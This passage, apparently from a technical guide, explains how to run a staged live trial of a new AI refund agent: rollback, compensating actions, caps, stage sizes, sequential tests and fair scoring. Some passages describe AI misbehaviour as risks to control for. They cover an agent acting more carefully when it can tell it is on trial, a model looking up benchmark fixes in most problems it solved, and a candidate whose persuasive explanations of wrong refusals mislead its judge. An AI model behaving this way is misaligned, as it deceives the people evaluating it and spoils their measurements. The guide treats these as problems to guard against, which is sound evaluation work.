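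The candidate's actions also need to be sorted by how far their effects can be remedied. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) divides actions beforehand into those that another action can fully make up for, those that it can partly make up for, and those with no remedy, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. For the refund agent, someone must therefore decide in writing whether the candidate may ever send a customer's data outside the company.

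### What rollback restores

Restoring the configuration and the routing is easy in a cohort trial because the incumbent is still running. AWS recommends an automated rollback that takes less than five minutes and restores a version the team has designated as known good. The previous version may not qualify, since the team might have released it only an hour ago.

The company should cut off the candidate's access at the gateway before it redirects the customers. Otherwise, copies in the middle of a conversation can keep making payments. Zhu and Wang number each generation of permissions so a gateway can reject requests with an old number. This stops new payments but not those the gateway has already sent.

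The company can restore memory only if it saved a snapshot or can reverse each change. The frozen candidate can't edit its stored lessons, but it may leave notes on customers' accounts, such as "suspected fraud". The company should use the manifest identifier to find those notes and remove them individually. Restoring the entire customer database from the first day's snapshot would also erase the record of refunds already paid, and the incumbent might pay them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which a restarted agent repeats irreversible actions.

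A rollback does not undo payments, messages or deletions. The company can only take a compensating action, a new action that makes up for the old one as far as possible.

| What the candidate did | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a refund that wasn't due | Ask the customer to return it | Some customers won't |
| Refused a valid refund | Pay it and apologise | The customer may have left or gone to the bank |
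| Sent a misleading message | Send a correction | The customer may have acted on the first message |
| Deleted a record | Restore it from a backup | Changes made since the backup are lost |
| Sent private data to the wrong person | Tell the people affected | The recipient has seen it |

When a case involved several steps, the usual method is to undo them in reverse order. Suppose the candidate paid a refund, cancelled the replacement parcel and emailed the customer. The company first corrects the email, then reinstates the parcel, then asks for the money back. A system named SagaLLM prepares a compensating step for each action, and *Always-On Agents* calls this the most principled approach to such effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM uses a language model to work out the details of those steps, and the model may invent details. The company can avoid that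 risk by writing the steps as ordinary code and saving the order number and amount when it makes the payment.

Companies can find few tested designs to copy in the research. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* analysed, only 27 included any way to roll back. Zhu and Wang consider compensation weaker than prevention for irreversible payments and messages, so the ledger should count each refund in full against the loss limit, even though some customers would return the money. Mohammadi found that counting only the expected loss allowed more useful work. But when the share of money recovered fell from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed them below it.

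AWS recommends rehearsing a rollback every quarter. The refund company should also rehearse one before stage 1, using a few test orders and including the compensating steps. The rehearsal may reveal that part of Lonkar's recovery package is missing, such as the old version of a tool or the steps for converting stored data back to its earlier format.

### How caps distort the comparison

A cap protects customers by blocking some of what the candidate would have done, so the trial also loses some of the evidence about the candidate. In one of Khan's live tests, an agent with a five-cent cap completed 22 of 40 tasks, and the budget software blocked the other 18. As with hand-offs, scoring the agent only on the tasks it completed would leave out those 18.

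A daily refund limit runs out in the afternoon, and sooner on busy days, so the cases it blocks aren't a random sample. Suppose 400 customers write to each arm on a busy day, and 100 in each arm are owed a $25 refund, or $2,500 per arm. Without a limit, both versions would pay all 100 correctly and succeed on 220 of the other 300 requests, for a total of 320 out of 400 (80%). If only the candidate has a $2,000 limit, it pays 80 refunds and the gateway blocks the other 20. Counting those as failures lowers its total to 300 out of 400 (75%), so it appears five points worse than the control even though it is equally good.

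The limit can also hide how bad a candidate is. A candidate that refunds $25 to every customer would use up the money after 80 customers, about 60 of whom weren't owed anything. The company would record $1,500 in wrong refunds, instead of the $7,500 it would have recorded without the limit.

The most obvious remedy is to give both arms the same limits, each with its own ledger. On that Monday, both versions would score 75%, and the false difference would disappear. But equal limits can also hide a real difference. If the control recognises only 80 of the 100 valid claims and the candidate recognises all of them, both pay 80 refunds under the limit. The trial then compares the versions under a cap that the company plans to relax after release.

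The other remedy is to count each cap hit as an outcome in the arm where it happened. This keeps every customer in the analysis and shows that the gateway blocked 20 of the candidate's payments and none of the control's. But on its own, it penalises the candidate for a limit the control doesn't have.

The refund company should therefore do both and set the pooled limit high enough that it rarely takes effect on an ordinary day. The gateway should log every payment it blocks, and someone who can't see which arm a payment came from should judge whether it was correct. Without the limit, the candidate's rate would have been between 75%, if none of the 20 payments blocked on that Monday were correct, and 80%, if all of them were. If the decision depends on where the rate falls in that range, the company needs another trial with a higher limit.

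The reason for hitting a limit also matters. If a candidate reaches its limit of 15 tool calls because it keeps looking up the same order, the candidate is at fault and the company should count the case as a failure. But a pooled limit can run out because Monday was busy, which isn't the candidate's fault. Before the trial, the company should write down how it will count each kind of hit and which kinds will end the trial immediately.

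## How large should each stage be, and how long may the trial run?

A larger stage gives a more precise result but exposes more customers to a faulty candidate, so the company must decide what each stage is for before choosing its size.

### What each stage is for

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how teams at LinkedIn, which was then running more than 5,000 experiments a year, expanded each experiment to more users. The average experiment went through four stages of about six days each, so it took almost a month to reach all users. Teams spent about as long on a stage with 5% of users as on one with 50%, although the two stages serve different purposes.

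Xu and colleagues divide a release into four phases:

1. Small early stages limit risk. The team moves on as soon as the risk looks tolerable, without waiting for a statistically significant result.
2. The stage with the most statistical power measures the effect, and lasts at least a week.
3. If engineers are worried about server load, they add brief stages, such as a day at 75%.
4. If the team expects the effect to change over time, it keeps a small group on the old version for a month or more.

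Most experiments need only the first two phases. In the refund trial, stage 1 limits risk and stage 2 measures the effect.

If a share q of users gets the new version and everyone else is the control, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). This term is 101 when q is 1%, 11.1 when q is 10%, and 4 when q is 50%. That is its lowest value, so an even split gives the most precise estimate. If an operator can include only 20% of users in an experiment, the best split is 10% of all users in each arm.

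Xu and colleagues argue that a trial on a small share of traffic can cost more than one on a large share. Suppose a change reduces revenue by 1%. At LinkedIn, two weeks at 10% of traffic would be too little to detect the loss, while two days at 50% would be enough. The longer trial exposes 1.4 days' worth of traffic (14 × 0.10) and the shorter one exposes 1.0 (2 × 0.50), so the longer trial loses 40% more revenue without detecting the loss.

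The argument about cost applies anywhere, but the argument about precision depends on whether the same users return. At LinkedIn, running an experiment for more than a week adds little precision, probably because the same members keep returning. If every visitor were new, two weeks at 10% would give less than half the variance of two days at 50%. Refund customers mostly write once, so each day brings new people, and precision depends mainly on the number of cases. If the requests in stage 2 arrive evenly over its 14 days, 5% of customers for the whole stage and 10% for half of it both give 10,000 cases per arm.

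### How many customers each arm needs

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. A common standard is 80% power with a 5% false alarm rate. With n customers in each arm and a success rate p, the smallest difference that meets this standard is about

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power, and they add up to 2.8. With p = 0.8 and n = 2,000, the result is 2.8 × 0.0126, or about 3.5 percentage points.

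| Customers per arm | Share of all customers per arm | Smallest drop detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (stage 1) | 1% | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 (stage 2) | 5% | 1.6 points |
| 25,000 | 12.5% | 1.0 point |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.5 points |

Detecting a drop half as large requires four times as many customers, so detecting a drop of half a point would require the whole customer base. The company should decide the smallest drop that would matter to it before it fixes the size of stage 2. If that drop is one point, 10,000 customers per arm are too few, because the trial would detect it only about 42% of the time.

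A larger control can add some precision without exposing more customers to the candidate. With 5% of customers on the candidate and 20% on the frozen control, the standard error is about a fifth smaller than with 5% on each. But more customers then miss any improvements to the ordinary service during the trial.

### How fast to enlarge the cohorts

In the example schedule from Zhao and colleagues, each arm at Uber gets 1% of users on the first day, 5% on the second, 20% on the third and 50% on the fourth. On the fifth day, everyone gets the new feature. Zhao and colleagues compare three ways of deciding when to enlarge the arms and by how much.

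In time-based enlargement, engineers choose the dates and the shares of users beforehand and follow that schedule unless an alarm goes off. In power-based enlargement, they calculate how many users the test needs to detect a drop of a chosen size by a deadline, and add only that many. If the drop seen so far is larger than the chosen size, fewer users are enough to confirm it, so the next stage is smaller.

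Risk-based enlargement gives the candidate the largest number of users for which the probability of exceeding an acceptable loss, given the results so far, stays below a limit. Suppose the refund company accepts a 10% chance that the candidate causes more than 300 extra failures in total. If stage 1 showed no difference between the arms, the standard error is 1.26 points, and there is roughly a 10% chance that the candidate is worse by more than 1.28 × 1.26 = 1.62 points. The candidate can then handle about 300/0.0162 = 18,500 requests in total. Stage 1 used 2,000, which leaves 16,500, so a stage of 10,000 is acceptable. If the candidate had finished stage 1 two points behind, the same calculation would leave only about 6,300.

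Zhao and colleagues tested these methods on data from a harmless release, to which they added an artificial deterioration averaging 5%. They ran each method on 200 random splits of the data.

| Method | Average time to detect the fault | Runs that exceeded the accepted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based, 5% on day 2 | 58 hours | 12% |
| Time-based, 10% on day 2 | 52 hours | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 hours | 14% |
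| Risk-based | 44 hours | 12% |

Doubling the share on the second day saved six hours but nearly doubled the number of runs with an excessive loss. The risk-based method was the fastest, but on purely simulated data it exceeded the accepted loss in about 10% of runs, against 5% for the slower time-based schedule. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with time-based enlargement because it is easy to implement and developers can see what it will do.

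*Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) extends the risk-based idea to the whole release. It sets one budget for harm and sizes each stage to limit the probability of using up that budget.

The refund company can combine the methods by fixing the dates and the maximum share of customers for each stage in advance, then repeating the risk calculation before stage 2. It can use the result to shrink or cancel the stage but never to enlarge it beyond the plan, so a lucky first week can't lead it to expose half the customers. Uber's daily steps would be too fast for refunds. They suit faults that appear within hours, such as app crashes.

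### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

With a 5% false alarm rate, two identical versions will appear to differ in one test out of 20. That rate assumes a single look at the results. If the team checks every day and stops at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and with 14 equally spaced checks the overall rate is about 20%.

The problem grows with time because the measured difference, counted in standard errors, keeps fluctuating even when the true difference is zero, and it will eventually pass 1.96 in either direction. A team that waits indefinitely for a significant result is certain to get one, as Johari, Pekelis and Walsh point out in *Always Valid Inference* (2015). They report that constant checking can more than double the false alarm rate within the first 10,000 observations.

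*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which the true difference was zero. When results were checked continuously, the ordinary test had raised a false alarm in about 35% of simulations by the time 2,500 people had responded. That rate depends on how early and how often people check. A test designed for repeated checks kept the false alarm rate below 5% in the same simulations.

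The company needs a test that keeps the false alarm rate at 5% even with constant monitoring. Forbidding anyone to look at the results early would also keep the rate at 5%, but it would be irresponsible when the candidate is handling customers' money.

### An interval that stays valid at every look

The mixture sequential probability ratio test, which Uber uses, as do Johari and colleagues, compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far. The first is that the arms are equal, and the second is a weighted mixture of possible differences. The test tracks the likelihood of the results under the second hypothesis divided by their likelihood under the first. This ratio starts at 1 and, if the arms are equal, behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, with no tendency to grow. Someone who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding $20. So if the test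 raises an alarm only when the ratio reaches 20, the false alarm rate is at most 5%, no matter how often people check the results.

The test can also be written as a confidence interval around the measured difference, with half-width

√[ V(V + τ)/τ × (−2 ln α − ln(V/(V + τ))) ].

V is the variance of the measured difference, α is the false alarm rate, and τ is the prior variance, which describes how large a difference the company expects. With 10,000 customers per arm,

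V = 0.16/10,000 + 0.16/10,000 = 0.000032.

A prior variance of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical difference of one percentage point. The half-width is then √(0.0000422 × 7.41) = 0.0177, or about 1.8 points. An ordinary interval for a single look has a half-width of 1.1 points, so allowing looks at any time makes the interval about 60% wider.

The company has to choose τ before the trial, and a larger value is better for catching serious faults, like the one in the candidate that succeeds on only 60% of requests. After the first day of stage 1, each arm has about 286 customers. With τ = 0.0001, the half-width is 36 points, so a 20-point gap doesn't trigger an alarm. With τ = 0.01, the half-width is 11 points, and the test almost certainly catches the fault that day, after about 57 extra failures instead of 400. The larger τ increases the half-width only slightly later on, from 1.8 to 1.9 points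 with 10,000 customers per arm.

A sequential test can also take longer to reach an answer than a fixed-size test. Johari and colleagues compared their sequential test with a fixed-size one on more than 40,000 past experiments. When they chose the fixed size knowing the true effect, the sequential test sometimes needed two or three times as much data. When the assumed effect was wrong by 30% or 50%, which is common in practice, the sequential test usually finished sooner.

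*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) names group sequential tests as another option, which allow a few planned looks, each with a stricter threshold. With two equally spaced looks, the company can use a threshold of about 0.029 at each and keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. At the end of stage 2, the half-width would be about 1.2 points. But if the company looked only at the end of each week, it would not catch a fault on the first day.

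The refund company can avoid most of this loss of precision by using different tests for harm and for benefit. The sequential test runs throughout the trial and can only stop it for harm. One ordinary analysis at the planned end then measures any improvement. Stopping for harm can't increase the chance that a useless candidate passes the final analysis, because it only removes candidates before that analysis.

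False alarms also accumulate across measures. If success rate, wrong refunds, complaints and response time can each stop the trial, the company can test each at the 1.25% level, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. Johari and colleagues prove that this limit still holds when the stopping time depends on the results. Both calculations assume that outcomes are independent, but outcomes of requests from the same customer may not be independent.

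### Why changing shares can mislead

Pooling results from several stages can make the better version look worse. Suppose a larger service receives 100,000 requests a week. In the first week, it gives the candidate 1% of them and the control the rest. In the second week, it splits them equally, and a delivery strike makes every case harder.

| Period | Candidate | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 90% of 1,000 | 89% of 99,000 |
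| Week 2 | 71% of 50,000 | 70% of 50,000 |
| Both weeks pooled | 71.4% of 51,000 | 82.6% of 149,000 |

The candidate is one point better in each week but 11 points worse in the pooled figures. Almost all of the candidate's cases came from the bad week, while two-thirds of the control's came from the good one. This is Simpson's paradox, which Uber avoids by keeping its arms equal in size.

The refund trial avoids this distortion because both arms grow from 2,000 to 10,000 customers on the same day. Unequal arms also avoid it if their ratio stays fixed, for example at one candidate customer for every four control customers. If the ratio has already changed, the analyst should calculate the difference within each stage and average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In the example, the difference is one point in both stages, so any weighted average gives the correct answer.

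### The duration cap

A trial needs a minimum length because customers and cases vary over the week. Xu and colleagues warn that a one-day experiment mostly measures heavy users, and that the effect of a conspicuous change can fade as people get used to it. They want the measuring stage to last at least one full week. The refund company should use whole weeks, so that each day of the week counts equally. A ten-day stage that began on a Monday would include two Mondays but only one Thursday. The comparison would still be fair, because both arms would cover the same days, but the result would be based on an unusual mix of requests.

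The minimum duration applies only to a favourable result. The company can stop the trial for harm after an hour, but if the candidate is ahead on Thursday, the trial still has to run through the weekend.

The whole trial may run for at most 21 days, and the company writes this limit into the router's settings before the trial starts. After 21 days, the router automatically sends all new requests to the incumbent.

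LinkedIn's system has the opposite default in its early stages. If the results are still undecided after seven days, it treats the change as having no effect and recommends enlarging the release, though an automatic release counts as failed once it passes a preset due date. Its test for early stages also accepts up to a 20% chance of enlarging a change that is too risky, because LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. That may be reasonable for a new page layout. The refund company can accept an undecided stage 1 if the risk calculation allows stage 2, but it should keep the incumbent if stage 2 is undecided.

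*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses this safer default. The software tests each retrained prediction model on a share of incoming cases before adopting it. If the correct answers needed for scoring don't arrive before a timeout, it restores the old model and alerts the operator. It also keeps the old model when the new one is neither clearly worse nor clearly better.

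Scoring continues after assignment ends. If a refund case has five days to reach a result, the last outcomes from stage 2 arrive on day 19 of that stage. The incumbent serves the customers in the meantime. Sadeghian and colleagues first estimated that a full cycle of retraining and testing would take 4,790 cases, but they had omitted the wait for correct answers in the two test stages. Including it raised the estimate to 6,390.

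The cap is hardest to enforce when the candidate is ahead and the result is nearly significant. Teams tend to extend trials that are nearly successful and let the others end. If a company doubles the data in every inconclusive trial and tests again at the 5% level, its false alarm rate rises to about 8%, and each further extension raises it more.

A sequential test lets a team change the maximum size after the trial starts while still controlling the rate of false alarms, which Johari and colleagues consider an advantage of their method. But the maximum also limits how long customers deal with an unproven agent and how far the frozen control falls behind the ordinary service, and no statistical test changes either of these. If the company still wants an answer, it should plan a new trial that is large enough to detect the effect it now expects.

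### Who may stop the trial early

Zhou recommends defining the stopping criteria before a limited rollout begins, and the company should assign a person or system to each criterion.

| Who or what | May stop the trial when |
|---|---|
| The gateway | The candidate calls a forbidden tool or reaches a cap that the company has marked as a stop condition |
| The monitoring software | The sequential test shows harm on any protected measure |
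| The engineer on call | Anything looks dangerous, at any hour and without asking permission |
| The head of customer service | Staff see a pattern of complaints that the measures miss |
| The candidate's developers | They find a fault in their own system |

Some events, such as the candidate showing one customer another customer's address, should stop the trial without any statistical analysis. Qi and colleagues recommend automatic rollback for alerts about leaked data and for unusual patterns of tool calls. For example, a candidate that suddenly looks up 50 orders per request may be under attack even if its success rate is normal.

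Anyone listed in the table should be able to stop the trial alone, but restarting it should require approval from someone outside the team that built the candidate. Otherwise, the developers could overrule every alarm they considered false. Whoever stops the trial should record the reason and the results at that point. Lonkar also wants the record to include any compensating actions, such as refunds to customers the candidate wrongly refused.

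### Slow caution against fast enlargement

Delaying a good candidate lets avoidable failures continue. Each of the 200,000 refund customers sends one request in stage 1 and another in stage 2, which makes 400,000 requests. The candidate handles only 2,000 + 10,000 = 12,000 of them. If its failure rate is two percentage points lower than the incumbent's, using it for the other 388,000 would have prevented about 7,800 failures. *Balancing Risk and Reward* notes that the losses from such delays add up quickly for companies that release thousands of features a year.

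If the candidate is two points worse, releasing it at once causes the same number of extra failures over the same three weeks. But those failures could continue for months, because without a control the company could easily mistake a two-point drop for a seasonal change. The trial delays a good candidate by three weeks, so it is the better choice unless nearly every candidate is an improvement.

A trial can run faster without giving up the control. Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past LinkedIn experiments with their automatic rules. Of these, 71% reached the measuring stage, in a median of 12 days, about half the time the teams had taken. The rules stopped the other 29% as too risky. Many of those may have been good changes, because the rules also treat a large improvement as a risk.

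The study by Sadeghian and colleagues is the strongest evidence here against caution. It simulated retraining on 13 data streams, including electricity prices and flight delays, whose patterns change over time, so an old model can go out of date. When retraining required few resources, removing the test stages, and with them the option to roll back, improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. The tests had rejected many new models that would have been better than the old ones.

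Those conditions differ from the refund company's. The old models were often already failing, so keeping them in use meant many wrong predictions. Every error was equally serious, and none was irreversible. The refund company's incumbent still succeeds on 80% of requests, and a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. If a new scam suddenly cut that rate to 50%, a shorter trial with larger arms would make sense.

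The study also doesn't support using the same window for every trial. The window is the number of cases on which the software judges a new model. The standard windows were 300 cases in the first test stage and 600 in the second. On one group of four streams, halving both windows improved the result, and so did doubling them. These windows would be far too small for the refund trial. Both of Sadeghian's models could predict the same case, which makes small differences easier to detect, yet detecting a difference of one point still took between about 1,700 and 6,800 cases, depending on how often only one of the two models was right. The refund trial lacks that advantage because two agents can't both pay the same refund.

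Sadeghian and colleagues conclude that unrepresentative windows harm decisions more than imprecise ones do. On the electricity data, one method of assigning cases made the accuracy estimate more than twice as precise but did not improve the result. The same method did help on two other streams, so the evidence is mixed. The reasoning still applies to refunds, because 10,000 requests from one quiet week can give a precise answer that holds only for quiet weeks. With a fixed number of cases, the company should therefore prefer 5% of customers for two weeks to 10% for one.

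The trial must also be shorter than the time between major changes in the work. Sadeghian's framework did best on streams where a full cycle of retraining and testing fitted between two changes, although only seven streams allowed that comparison and one favourable result reversed with a different type of model. If the refund policy changes every month, a three-week trial leaves about a week to use the winner under the policy it was tested on. The company could run only the two-week second stage, at a smaller share, and accept that it would detect only larger drops. Or it could start each trial on the day a new policy takes effect.

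## What makes the scoring of the two arms fair?

Adding customers makes a comparison more precise, but it can't correct for one arm having better tools or a more lenient judge. The judge is the person, program or language model that scores the answers.

### Equal or declared conditions

A candidate may spend more computing time on each request than the incumbent does, and this may be what its developers improved. The company should allow it and report the extra time next to the success rate. But conditions the company sets for the agents, such as server size, are not part of either version and should be the same for both.

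| Condition | What to keep equal | What to report for each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Start, end and hours of service | Outages that hit only one arm |
| Tools | Access to the same systems and data | Tools that are part of the candidate's design |
| Compute | Server size and time limits | Model calls and cost per request |
| Retries | How often the surrounding software resends a failed request | Retries that the agent makes itself |
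| Human help | Approval rules, and the team that takes hand-offs | Staff minutes per assigned case |
| Measures | Definitions, deadlines and exclusions, in writing before the trial | Every later change, with its date |

Differences in test conditions can affect scores more than differences between versions. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by six percentage points between the best- and worst-equipped set-ups.

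Access to information can matter even more. Cursor, which makes a code editor, audited agents on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the problems it solved. When Cursor sealed the code's history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. If Cursor had restricted only Opus, Composer would have scored higher, 74.7% to 73.0%.

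Retries are easy to overlook because they often happen in software that neither team wrote. Suppose again that two-thirds of refund requests are simple, and the incumbent succeeds on 90% of those and 60% of the hard ones. If the software could recognise every failure and try once more, with a fresh chance of success, the overall rate would rise from 80% to

2/3 × 0.99 + 1/3 × 0.84 = 94%.

Real software detects only some failures, such as an error from the payment tool. But even a small part of that 14-point gain, if only one arm received it, would far exceed the differences the trial is meant to find.

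Scoring should be based on what happened rather than what the agent reported. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent tells the customer the flight is booked, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. The refund company should likewise check the payment provider's records, and count each result under the arm the customer was assigned to.

The company also has to choose its main measure before anyone sees results, because a team that chooses afterwards can usually find one that makes the candidate look better. If two identical versions are compared on ten independent measures at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

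### How much an unchanged agent varies

Even under equal conditions, the same agent gets different scores on the same questions. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a financial research agent seven times on 18 questions without changing anything. The agent reads company filings to answer the questions, and another model marks each answer against a list of criteria. The seven runs passed 119, 116, 120, 123, 105, 116 and 109 of the 149 criteria. The cost also varied by up to 17% from one run to the next.

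Galeone and colleagues also tested software that proposes changes to the agent and keeps a change if it raises the pass rate by at least one percentage point in a single run. One point is about 1.5 criteria, so a gain of two criteria is enough. Of the 42 ways to pick one of the seven runs as the old version and another as the new one, 19 show a gain of at least two criteria. A change that did nothing would therefore pass the test about 45% of the time.

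The software kept one change that gained seven criteria, the same as the difference between the last two unchanged runs. After a second change, the agent passed 130 criteria, more than in any of the seven runs and 14 points above the run it started from. On nine questions that were new to the software, the gain shrank to 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.3 to +7.2).

A separate attempt to cut costs did hold up on the same nine questions. Before opening them, Galeone and colleagues had decided to count a saving as real only if the whole confidence interval lay below 0.83 of the original cost, which matched the largest drop between consecutive runs with no change to the system. The cheaper version cost 0.34 of the original, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.58. To keep conditions equal, they ran the old and new versions back to back and reversed the order on alternate rounds. For the accuracy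 test, they instead reused earlier runs of the old version, so a change at the model provider could have affected only one side. Nine questions about one agent are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but they do show that the one-point threshold was too low for this agent.

Coding agents vary in the same way. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. They estimate that detecting a two-point gain with 80% power takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point gain takes 36.

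Many published improvements are small enough for this to matter. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) found a median margin of 3.4 points across nine papers on self-improving agents. Confirming a gap of that size takes 5 to 23 independent runs of each method, depending on the benchmark. A quarter of the margins were 1.2 points or less, and confirming a 1.2-point gap takes 33 to 181 runs of each method.

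Most of the variation can come from a few borderline cases. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration of a coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, but it passed the other 16 in some runs and failed them in others. For the refund company, repeating an offline test a few times is therefore also an easy way to find the kinds of request the agent handles unreliably.

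In the live trial, each agent handles a request only once. The standard error of 0.57 percentage points for stage 2 already includes the agent's randomness as well as the differences between customers, so handling it once is not a problem in itself. But the formula for this error is valid only if requests succeed or fail independently, and an overloaded server can make hundreds fail together.

### Testing the incumbent against itself

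An A/A test, in which both arms run the same version, can reveal such problems. Before stage 1, the company can run a frozen copy of the incumbent in each arm for a week, using the servers, router, logs and judge planned for the trial. Any large difference must then come from chance or from the setup. The test exposes no customer to an unproven agent, but it delays the trial by a week.

A single A/A test with no alarm proves little, because even a faulty analysis will often raise none. The company should also split that week's customers into imaginary arms 200 times, as it did to check its hash function, and run the full analysis on each split. At a 5% false alarm rate, it should see about ten alarms. If it sees 30, the analysis underestimates how much results vary by chance.

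A common reason is that the analysis treats several requests from one customer as independent. A customer with a complicated account may fail with the agent every time, so the fourth failure adds little information to the first three. Suppose an arm has 10,000 requests from 2,500 customers who send four each. If ρ is the correlation between outcomes of the same customer and m is the number of requests per customer, the variance is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

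1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 10,000 requests give the company only as much information as 4,000 independent ones. If the company's test doesn't correct for this, its false alarm rate is more than 20% instead of 5%, even if the company looks at the results only once.

The effect is smaller in the refund trial, where each customer sends one request per stage and only 2,000 of the 10,000 customers in each arm take part in both stages. If the company pooled the two stages, the same correlation would make the variance about 17% larger than the usual formula gives.

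Zhao and colleagues found the problem at Uber with simulated A/A tests. They took a week of data on three measures, split the users at random into two groups that had received the same service, and applied their sequential test every hour, 168 times in all. The test produced too many false alarms because one user could contribute many sessions. When they estimated the variance in a way that allowed for this, the false alarm rate fell below 5%. The corrected tests were about equally good at detecting an artificial 5% change.

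Three methods worked, and Uber chose the grouped jackknife because it needs only a few totals instead of every record:

1. Use a hash to divide the customers in one arm into R groups, such as ten, keeping all of a customer's requests together.
2. Calculate the arm's overall success rate, X.
3. Calculate the rate again with the first group left out, then with only the second left out, and so on. Call these rates X₁ to X_R.
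4. Estimate the variance of X as (R − 1)/R × Σ(X_r − X)².

Suppose the overall rate is 80%, and leaving out one group at a time gives 80.2% five times and 79.8% five times. The variance is 0.9 × 10 × 0.002² = 0.000036, so the standard error is 0.6 percentage points. The usual formula for 10,000 independent requests gives 0.4 percentage points. The analyst calculates the other arm's variance in the same way and adds the two to get V, the variance used in the sequential test's confidence interval. With only ten groups, the variance estimate is rough, and Zhao and colleagues note that more groups improve it.

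The hash for the groups needs its own salt. Everyone in the candidate arm has an assignment bucket between 0 and 499, so if the company formed ten groups from blocks of 1,000 buckets, the whole arm would fall into the first group.

### Hiding the arm

Some outcomes need judgement, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. A judge who knows which answer came from the new version may favour it or look harder for faults. The company should mix the cases from both arms in random order, put them in the same layout, and remove version names and manifest identifiers.

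Galeone and colleagues used blinding of this kind to check an automatic diagnosis of why their agent failed. Four models read the records of 20 failures and explained each one without seeing the diagnosis. Claude Opus 5, also one of the four readers, then judged whether each reader's explanation described the same fault as the diagnosis, with the two unlabeled and in random order. They matched in 75 of 80 comparisons. The readers were all language models, so they may share mistakes that a financial analyst would catch.

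A reply's style can still reveal which arm it came from. If the candidate writes shorter replies, a judge will soon learn to recognise them. The company can test for this by asking each judge to guess the arm for 200 cases, half from each. Someone guessing at random would get about 100 right, and 115 or more only about once in 50 attempts. If the judges do much better than chance, the company should rely more on outcomes that need no judgement, such as whether the right amount reached the right customer.

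The candidate should not be able to tell that it is on trial either, because it might then act more carefully than it will after release. The company can keep words such as "trial" and "candidate" out of the prompts, tool names and error messages, and have the gateway send the same messages to both arms. A live trial is easier to hide than an offline test because the customers and their requests are real. Customers should get the same greeting in both arms, including any notice that they are talking to an AI agent.

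The analyst can also work blind, with the arms labelled A and B until the company has decided which records to exclude. Otherwise, someone who knows that the candidate is doing worse may be quicker to find a reason to exclude its failures.

### When a judge errs more on one version

Hiding names does not make a judge equally accurate on both versions. Suppose a model used as a judge accepts 90% of the control's real successes and wrongly accepts 30% of its failures. With a true success rate of 80%, the control's score is

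0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 78%.

If the judge made errors at the same rates on both versions, its errors would shrink any measured difference between them but leave the better version ahead. A candidate with a true rate of 82% would score 79.2%, so its two-point lead would appear as 1.2 points.

Now suppose the candidate succeeds on only 78% of requests, but explains its wrong refusals so well that the judge accepts 40% of its failures. Its score is 0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.40 = 79%. It is two points worse than the control but appears one point better, although the judge has not changed.

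Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how often this happens when one version of an agent replaces another. The main test used 35 publicly released coding agents and 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Three language models read each agent's code without running it and judged whether it solved the problem. Li then compared their verdicts with the results of automated tests. Before collecting the verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of versions to compare, most of them an older and a newer model, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges.

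In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors depended on the version. With a simulated judge whose errors depended only on the problem and on whether the code worked, the same result appeared in about 1% of comparisons. On the same problems, the real judges accepted faulty code from the stronger half of the agents at a rate 21 to 26 percentage points higher than from the weaker half. Li also reports this pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, though on the same 250 problems.

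In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge declared an improvement that the tests could not establish. For one of these upgrades, the tests measured a change of −0.4 points, while two judges estimated +8.0 and +9.6. Some of the upgrades may still have been real improvements, since the newer version scored higher on the tests in six of the eight comparisons. No judge confidently picked a version that the tests showed to be worse. The usual danger on these tasks was overconfidence, even though all three judges ranked the 35 agents roughly as the tests did.

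A second experiment is closer to the refund agent's work, and in that one a judge did reverse the result. The experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations that software scores by checking the final state of a database. On retail tasks, the software scored OpenAI's GPT-4o 9 points lower than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, judged the conversations, GPT-4o scored 17.8 points higher (confidence interval 11.8 to 24.1).

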